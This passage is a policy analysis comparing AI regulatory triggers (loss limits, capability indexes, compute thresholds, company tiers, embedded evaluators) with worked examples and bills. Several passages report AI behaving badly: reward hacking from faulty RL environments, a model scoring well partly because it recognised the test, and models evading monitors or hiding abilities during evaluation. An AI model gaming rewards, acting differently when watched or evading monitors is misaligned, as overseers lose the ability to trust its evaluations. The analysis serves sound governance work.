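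| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order, and by less than two points. That model also shows how loss can give early warning, because by August Anthropic had almost reached the loss of Fable 5.2, which it had not yet released. Loss seems to rank one company's models fairly well while the company's post-training methods change slowly. It failed in 2024 and 2025, when RL was a new input, and new inputs are one of the main things a trigger for sudden jumps has to catch.

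Claude Mythos Preview may have been a large exception, even in 2026. It had the same loss as Fable 5, 0.250, but the index score Anthropic gave it in April was 159.2, almost 11 points below Fable 5's. Some of that gap could come from changes to the index between April and December.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found an acceleration in OpenAI's loss that points to the opposite problem, because OpenAI's index scores did not speed up to match. A given fall in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of index points. Cotra still welcomed OpenAI's data and called loss a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

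Ivanov estimated how much a loss limit would slow progress. He predicted the index scores of open-weight reasoning models from the underlying base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov notes that this may still be worthwhile.

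The real effect could be smaller. Ivanov's data start in January 2025, after the first reasoning models. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. That is more than three times the rate Ivanov found. Companies that could not improve pretraining would also move researchers and chips to post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate would hold under those conditions.

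### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily raise its measured loss. Developers normally adjust the parameters less and less towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could also add other training goals alongside predicting the next token, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds. A mismatch between the format of the test text and the training text would also raise the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that none of these changes has to weaken the model after RL.

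Customers never see pretraining loss, so they would not punish a company for a high one. Even a company that did not intend to cheat would have a reason to choose the training method with the higher loss if two methods led to equally good products.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it can be as capable as its developer likes. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in every thousand is of a certain kind, and the model gives it a probability of 10^−30 instead of one half. The average loss rises by about 0.07, more than twice the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5.

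Loss also depends on how confident a model is. A model that chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 90%, has a loss of 0.33. A second model that is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice 99% has a higher loss, 0.38, because confident mistakes add much more to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds more generally that a more confident model needs a large enough gain in accuracy to achieve a lower loss. An overconfident new model could therefore be more accurate than its predecessor and still have a higher loss.

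In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise a model's loss while barely harming its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game. An auditor with access to the training records could probably find crude tricks like the missing Z. Ordinary design choices are harder to police, because a company may have good technical reasons for them.

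### Whether a limit would make training riskier

Kaplan's third objection is about safety. If developers could not improve pretraining, they might take smaller, cheaper base models and apply far more RL. They could even reintroduce next-token prediction in the RL stage, where the limit would not apply to it.

Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. A scoring mistake can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, and more intensive training strengthens this behavior. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

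Kaplan also published misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through post-training together. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

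The comparison also leaves open the main question of whether a loss limit is dangerous. To find out, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models, one with stronger pretraining and the other with more RL, but these four models differ in capability.

Stronger pretraining has its own danger, which Pachocki's milestone addresses. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models. Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that better pretraining also produces better monitoring models. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted.

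Loss may therefore be better suited to Pachocki's narrower purpose than to general regulation. If the main fear is a model that can think through a harmful plan without writing any of it down, a measure of the raw model is relevant however the finished model scores on benchmarks.

A limit could also cause a sudden jump when it is relaxed. Lorica cites Anthropic's point that companies could find better training methods while they wait, and Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument. At the rates used earlier, a year of waiting would leave companies with methods six times as efficient and four times as much compute. The first large run after the limit was relaxed would then have 24 times the effective compute of the last one, a full year's progress in a single model. Stein-Perlman would rather cap companies' compute or delay the use of new models.

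### Comparing companies

Mowshowitz considers loss highly useful but sees two obvious problems. Loss covers only pretraining, which he thinks leaves out at least half of what matters. It also varies with a company's tokenizer, training methods and data, which makes it hard to regulate or compare.

Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so a single limit for all companies would make its models appear closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right about the arithmetic. A tester can divide the total loss on a text by its number of characters, which is the same for every company. Ivanov also adjusted his figures for tokenizers.

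Choosing a fair text is harder. OpenAI uses its own private code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors, and its models may be better than others at predicting OpenAI's style of programming. A regulator could collect a secret text written after the training data of every model ended. It would need to replace that text as new models came out and rerun the older models on the new text to keep the results comparable. It would also need access to each company's raw models, which companies rarely release.

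Mowshowitz suggests starting by tracking each company's own models over time, even if nobody can compare the companies at first. A law could do the same by setting the limit as a percentage fall in loss from a reference model. OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to its internal model of November 2026. Anthropic's also fell by 19%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its internal model of the same month. A relative limit would have treated the two companies almost identically. But equal percentages don't necessarily mean equal progress, because some texts are harder to predict than others, even for a perfect model.

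### How a capability index works

A capability index avoids Kaplan's first objection because testers measure the finished model, after RL. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch's index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and benchmarks in place of exam questions.

The basic formula is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(θ − δ)))

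Here p is the share of a benchmark that the model gets right, θ is the model's ability, δ is the benchmark's difficulty, and β sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a β of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 gets 27%, one with 150 gets 73% and one with 160 gets 88%. The index works in the other direction, from results to ability:

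θ = δ + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

A new model that scores 80% on this benchmark has an estimated ability of about 154. The same model scores 40% on a second benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same β, which implies an ability of about 151. The best fit to both scores is an ability of about 152, which predicts 77% on the first benchmark and 43% on the second.

Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a computer finds the abilities, difficulties and values of β that together best fit all the results. Adding 10 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them.

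### An index as a legal trigger

The choice of benchmarks can decide whether a model is above a threshold. Suppose the new model in the example is especially good at programming, and the index adds a programming benchmark with a difficulty of 155, on which the model scores 70%. The model's best-fit capability score rises from 152 to about 157. If the legal threshold were 155, adding the benchmark would bring the model under the law even though its capabilities hadn't changed. Real indexes use many more benchmarks, so adding one usually matters less.

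Scores also change when Epoch updates the index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one. The difference is small, but the developer of a model near the threshold could gain or lose legal duties because of new test results for other companies' models.

Different organisations' versions can be much further apart. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* notes that the internal and external data overlap very little. The two versions rank the seven older models in the first table in the same order, with scores that differ by at most about two points. But Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's, so a threshold of 170 would cover it only on Anthropic's.

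The chart Kaplan published also compares models tested under different conditions. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This is understandable, since Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's internal set-ups, but it could make Claude look stronger.

A law could name one edition of an index, with a fixed list of benchmarks, reference models and test settings. The threshold would then have a clear meaning, at least until the best models scored too high for the benchmarks to tell them apart. The regulator would then have to issue new editions and convert the old threshold each time, and developers would have a financial interest in how it was converted.

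Developers now want high scores because customers compare them, but a regulatory trigger would give developers a reason to want low ones. Kaplan argues that an index is still much harder to game than loss, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could more easily catch the lie.

That argument is convincing for products on the market, where outsiders can run the tests themselves. It is weaker for internal models, which have no customers. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. A company could get a lower score for such a model by testing it with a small computing budget or basic tools and describing those conditions accurately, without weakening the model or inventing results.

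### Kaplan's three measures

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan replied with a proposal to keep loss as an early warning and add three measures. The first is a finished model's general capability, for which he suggested an index like Epoch's. The second is how well the model can evade safety monitors. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research, along with how much of that work still involves people.

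The first measure would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The second tests directly for the problem behind Pachocki's milestone, whereas loss is only indirect evidence that the problem is getting worse. But a model that evades monitors well might also hide that ability during a test. The third is the hardest to put into law, because METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data.

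Kaplan wants the figures checked by embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to its staff's. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea. Embedded evaluators could test unreleased models and see whether the company had used a weak set-up. Kaplan also links the measures to Amodei's waiting period, which would give evaluators time to finish before researchers used a new model to develop the next one.

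A law that used these measures would need a threshold for each and a rule for models that cross only one. One model might have a very high index score but rarely get past the monitors, while a weaker model gets past them often. A rule based on the average of the two measures could miss both models. A rule that applied to any model that crossed either threshold would cover both, but it would also produce more false alarms.

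## Using compute and capability triggers together

Most proposals that combine compute and capability triggers apply their main duties only to models that meet both conditions, usually a compute threshold and then a test result. Governments then have far fewer models to test than if either condition were enough, but the duties don't apply to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold or that the test fails to identify.

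### A discovery and a copy

Suppose a large AI company's best model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 160 on a capability index. Regulators fear what a model that scores 163 could do. The company then finds a training method that improves a model as much as using ten times the compute would. In January it starts training a new model with this method, again using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It finishes at the end of March, uses the model internally and releases it in June. In December a small firm that copied the method releases a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

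The large company would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to build its new model with the older methods, and the small firm would have needed 5 × 10^25. At the pace of progress used in earlier examples, ten times the effective compute adds about 11 points, so the new models score about 171 and just over 164. Both are above 163, which the older methods would have reached with about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the gain is in pretraining and the scaling exponent is 0.05, the large company's new model has a loss 11% below its old model's, and the small firm's model has a loss 4.5% below the old model's. A loss limit that matched an index score of 163 would be 3% below the old model's loss. If the gain is in reinforcement learning (RL) instead, the large company's loss does not change, and the small firm's is about 7% higher because it uses a quarter of the compute.

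| Trigger | Pretraining gain: large company | Pretraining gain: small firm | RL gain: large company | RL gain: small firm | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Yes, before training | No | Yes, if RL compute counts | No | The company's training plan |
| 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | No | The company's training plan |
| Loss limit | Yes, early in pretraining | Yes, late in pretraining | No | No | The company's training records |
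| Index limit of 163 | Yes, after training | Probably, after training | Yes, after training | Probably, after training | Whoever runs the benchmarks |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, if they cover the ability | The same, if anyone tests it | Likely for cyberattacks, less so for biology | The same, if anyone tests it | The company or outside testers |
| Coverage by company | Already covered | No | Already covered | No | Company accounts |

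The threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the large company's new model for the same reason it covered the old one, so it doesn't show regulators that anything has changed. Coverage also depends on which compute the law counts. If the company used 60% of its compute on RL, pretraining took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a law that counted pretraining alone would not cover the model.

The loss limit gives the earliest sign of the jump itself. If the gain is in pretraining, the large company crosses the limit about a fifth of the way through its run, and the small firm about three-quarters through. Both might cross somewhat later in practice, since much of the fall in loss comes at the end of a run. If the gain is in RL, neither company crosses the limit.

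The index limit catches both kinds of gain, but the small firm's model is only slightly above the limit of 163. If its score has a 95% range five points wide, the measured result would fall below 163 about one time in eight. The entries for the small firm also assume that someone measures its model, which a law would have to ensure.

### Compute as a filter, evaluation as the decision

Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter and would use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. They reject evaluations as the first filter because developers cannot run them easily or early enough. A law could also require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that turned out to be unnecessary.

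The Institute for Law & AI takes a similar position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It treats a threshold as a reason for further scrutiny and calls for a mechanism to update it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers should state the outcome they want from each duty and then choose a threshold that fits. Disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting could therefore have different thresholds, and some could depend on how many users a model has.

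With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, the large company notifies the regulator before January. In the spring, testers find that the finished model is well above 163, whether the gain came from pretraining or RL. The results come early enough to affect internal use if the law makes the company wait for them. The small firm never has to notify anyone, so nobody has to test its model. With a filter at 10^26, nobody has to test either model.

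A filter that misses a model also prevents its evaluation, so a better test cannot make up for a bad filter. If the filter covers a share f of dangerous models and the test recognises a share s of those, the system catches

f × s

of the total. A filter that covers six out of ten dangerous models, followed by a test that recognises 80% of them, catches 4.8 on average. A perfect test would raise this to six. Widening the filter to cover nine of the ten, with the original test, would raise it to 7.2.

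Regulators would also struggle to notice the problem, because they would get test results only for models above the compute threshold. The threshold is most likely to miss a dangerous model just after the discovery of a more efficient method, because developers can then build such a model with less compute.

There is still a good argument for this design. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that responsible development at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. In the example, tests in the spring would warn the government about eight months before the small firm released its copy, but only because the company that made the discovery was above the filter. If the small firm had found the method first, nobody else might have known about it until the release.

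Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. Liability for harm is one candidate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. Liability might also be weak here. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat compute as a sign of whether harm was foreseeable. The small firm could then argue that nobody would have expected a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous.

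### Using test results to move the threshold

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip controls, tracking and licences that could stop training runs above a set size. They reject dangerous-capability evaluations as the main trigger because people can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. A compute threshold also lets a government act before the model exists.

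Al Ramiah and colleagues would use evaluations to keep the compute threshold up to date. An expert panel would track results on a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model matched the previous state of the art with less compute. The panel would need to know only how much performance a given amount of compute now yields, so the tests would not have to identify any particular danger. They add that the threshold would need a substantial safety margin while evaluations remain imprecise.

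If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, tests of the large company's model would show that 2 × 10^25 FLOP now achieves what used to take 2 × 10^26. The panel could then lower the threshold to 10^24, which would cover the small firm. It would have only a few months to do so between the first test results and the start of the firm's training in the autumn. If the threshold starts at 10^26, the panel might have to wait for the model's public release in June. A tenfold cut would then lower the threshold only to 10^25, which would still not cover the small firm.

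The adjustment also applies to companies that don't have the new method. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and older techniques would now be above the threshold, even though it is no more capable than before. That might be acceptable if the duty is to register the model, but it is a heavy burden if the duty is to stop training.

A gain in RL is harder to translate into a new threshold. It might improve programming as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but improve biology only as much as a doubling would. The panel would have to decide which figure to use, and an average across tests could be wrong for the danger that matters most.

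A regulator that can update a compute threshold also needs to be able to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* praises the European Commission's power to revise the AI Act's threshold. By contrast, the main bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 but not lower it. The official would have to consider algorithmic efficiency, although better efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the threshold. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

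### Covering the company

A law can instead place duties on companies that cover whatever models they build. The FRONTIER Act does this in tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones must also let a licensed outside organisation assess them continuously and give it access to unredacted records.

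The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, says it concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But a company belongs to any of these tiers only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. If the large company in the example had never done so, the law would not apply to it at all, however much it earned. As under SB 53, a single earlier run of that size would bring the company under the law, but it would not make the new model a "frontier model", so the required safety framework would not cover that model.

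The House referred the bill to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session starts in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal has a lower compute threshold. 虎嗅网's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) reports that it covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The article lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as companies that currently qualify.

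This rule covers the large company in the example before it makes its discovery. Its duties apply even if nobody recognises the jump, and whether the gain is in pretraining or RL. They can also extend to experiments and internal models, which a trigger tied to each release would cover late.

The rule does not cover the small firm, because its model is below 10^25 FLOP and the firm has little money. Removing only the compute test or only the money test would still leave it out. If the model succeeds commercially, the firm may eventually come under the rule, but perhaps not for years. Once a company qualifies as large, the FRONTIER Act gives it another 90 days to publish its framework.

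Amodei cites the revenue tests in California's and New York's laws as a way to spare small companies. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that such exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. One plausible reason is that large customers or investors might ask small companies to meet the same standards anyway.

### A frontier that moves with the best models

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' definition covers models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so it doesn't require a threshold in operations. On the index in the example, a year is worth about 15 points, so when the large company releases its model at 171, the law covers every model that scores 156 or more. The small firm's model, at just over 164, seems to be covered by a comfortable margin.

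But the firm releases its model six months later. If the best score keeps rising at 15.5 points a year, it will be about 179 by then, and the cut-off will be just under 164. The copy scores about half a point above that, so the law covers it. If the firm had taken eight months, the cut-off would have passed 166, and the law would not have covered the model, even though its abilities were the same.

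A relative law also has to define which models can set the record. If unreleased models count, the cut-off rises in March, when the large company finishes training, and other developers could lose or gain duties because of a model they don't know exists. If only public models count, the cut-off rises in June, and the large company could keep its rivals under regulation for longer by delaying its release.

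Under the AI Act, the large company's model would meet both the relative standard and the compute threshold. The small firm's model, already well behind the leaders in December, would meet neither, so the Commission would have to designate it on other grounds, such as its autonomy or reach.

A sounder combination would use the relative definition to decide which models to examine for unknown dangers, and a fixed capability threshold for dangers that testers already understand. The small firm's model would then stay under the rules for cyberattacks, for example, however far ahead the leaders moved.

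### Evaluators inside the company

Reports and scheduled tests leave the company in control of much of the evidence. In September, Amodei admitted that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The writer Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a remedy. He says that Anthropic has since begun working with some, and that a White House accord with AI companies recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry.

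Embedded evaluators are one of five principles in Amodei's November outline for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through in turn:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
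- Every frontier company would have to open its safety practices and risk controls to embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit", such as the waiting period described earlier, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Together, the principles would reach the large company sooner than any other design here. If the evaluators could see research results, they might learn of the new method during small experiments in the autumn. The company would have to assess the risks in January, before it had a model to test, and again when internal use began in the spring. The regulator would hear from people who had seen the experiments as well as from the company. A gain in RL would be just as visible as one in pretraining.

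By contrast, under the reporting rules in Anthropic's June proposal, a training run could go unreported for months. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. A report finished in December might not mention a January training run, and the next would be due in June, when the model could already be on sale.

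Evaluators' access can serve as a trigger only if the law also specifies what they must do when they learn of a tenfold gain. The FRONTIER Act requires its licensed assessors to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. A promising experiment in the autumn is not an imminent risk, so that rule would not apply until the model existed, and might not apply even then. A separate duty to report unexpectedly large advances would make much better use of the evaluators' access.

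Staffing may not be a major obstacle. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to assess Anthropic, so similar assessments of five companies would need about 13 people. Those people would cover only the pace of research, and biology and cybersecurity would need other specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal testing requirement has force only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It suggests that with only about five leading companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

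A company may also choose a lenient private evaluator. Anthropic's June proposal would require evaluators with no financial ties to the company, and The Decoder reports that it also includes a system for rating and assigning them. Assigning evaluators would do more to prevent a lenient choice than rating them, because a company that picks its own evaluator can still pick the most lenient of those with good ratings.

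The small firm would have no embedded evaluators under any financial threshold like those above. Mandatory testing would cover its model only if the law defined "frontier" by capability and someone had already measured the model's capabilities.

### Closing the gap below the filter

The most direct remedy is a low compute filter that triggers only light duties. The filter would have to be no higher than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what the older methods needed, to cover every model that could score 163 after a tenfold gain. The small firm would then have to register its model in the autumn and run a short set of automated tests. This protects only against gains up to the size the filter was set for, so after another tenfold gain the regulator would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

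Under the earlier assumptions about chip prices, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $5 million, which many start-ups can afford. If 1,000 models a year were above the filter and testing cost $20,000 per model, the total would be $20 million. That is small for the industry, although $20,000 might matter to a university laboratory. False alarms would be a larger burden. If nearly all the models were harmless and the test cleared 90% of harmless models, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A study of 400 people for each flagged model would take 640,000 hours of participants' time, so regulators would need a quicker second test to remove most of the false alarms.

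24/7 Wall St. quotes Sacks as accepting that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A low compute filter conflicts with that condition. It would be easier to defend if models with unremarkable scores faced no duties beyond registration.

Another remedy is a duty to report large gains in efficiency. It is the only one of the three that uses the discovery itself as the trigger. The large company would report the tenfold gain to the regulator before it started training in January. The regulator could then treat the planned run as equivalent to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and begin lowering the filter almost a year before the copy came out.

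Each report would have to describe the total improvement since the previous report. If a company had to report only single discoveries worth more than fivefold, it could count a tenfold method as two improvements of about 3.2 times each and report neither. A year of ordinary progress, about sixfold, would also go unreported if it came in small steps. For RL, no loss curve would show the gain, so the company could instead report how far a model's scores exceeded the company's own forecast. The company might still underestimate a method whose advantage appears only in large runs.

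Companies would object that such gains are among their most valuable secrets, which is why Anthropic redacted them from METR's assessment. A leak could also cause the copying that the regulator wanted to prepare for. The report should therefore give the size of the gain and how the company measured it, but not how the company achieved it. Even the size is sensitive, because rivals would search harder if they knew a tenfold improvement existed. The duty would have to apply to every developer to cover a small firm that made the discovery itself, and the regulator would have trouble enforcing it against companies it had never heard of.

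The remaining safeguard in the small firm's case is a power to designate individual models. After the December release, outside testers could find that the model scored about 164 and alert the regulator, who could bring the model under the law without changing any threshold. This works for both kinds of gain, but only once customers have access to the model, or even copies of its parameters.

The FRONTIER Act includes no such power. Its emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only for models above 10^26 FLOP, so officials could not use them against either model in the example. They would have to rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes, like the export controls they used against Anthropic in June.

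Designation gives officials a lot of discretion, and companies fear that officials will use it unpredictably. Stanton quotes Amodei's demand for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The FRONTIER Act usefully limits its emergency orders. The Secretary must give reasons for an order and state the conditions for lifting it. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, and at a hearing the Secretary has to justify the order.

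Limits can also make a power almost unusable. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. 虎嗅网 reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No publicly disclosed AI incident has met that standard, according to the article. Amodei's November principles would allow the government to block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk", a standard that is easier to meet but much vaguer.

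A standard that strict makes sense for halting a model but not for designating one for testing, because the regulator would have to prove the danger before it could order the tests that might reveal it. For the small firm, a strong result on public benchmarks should be enough to require a full evaluation within a fixed number of weeks. If the regulator then wanted to withdraw the model, it could use the evaluation as evidence in court.
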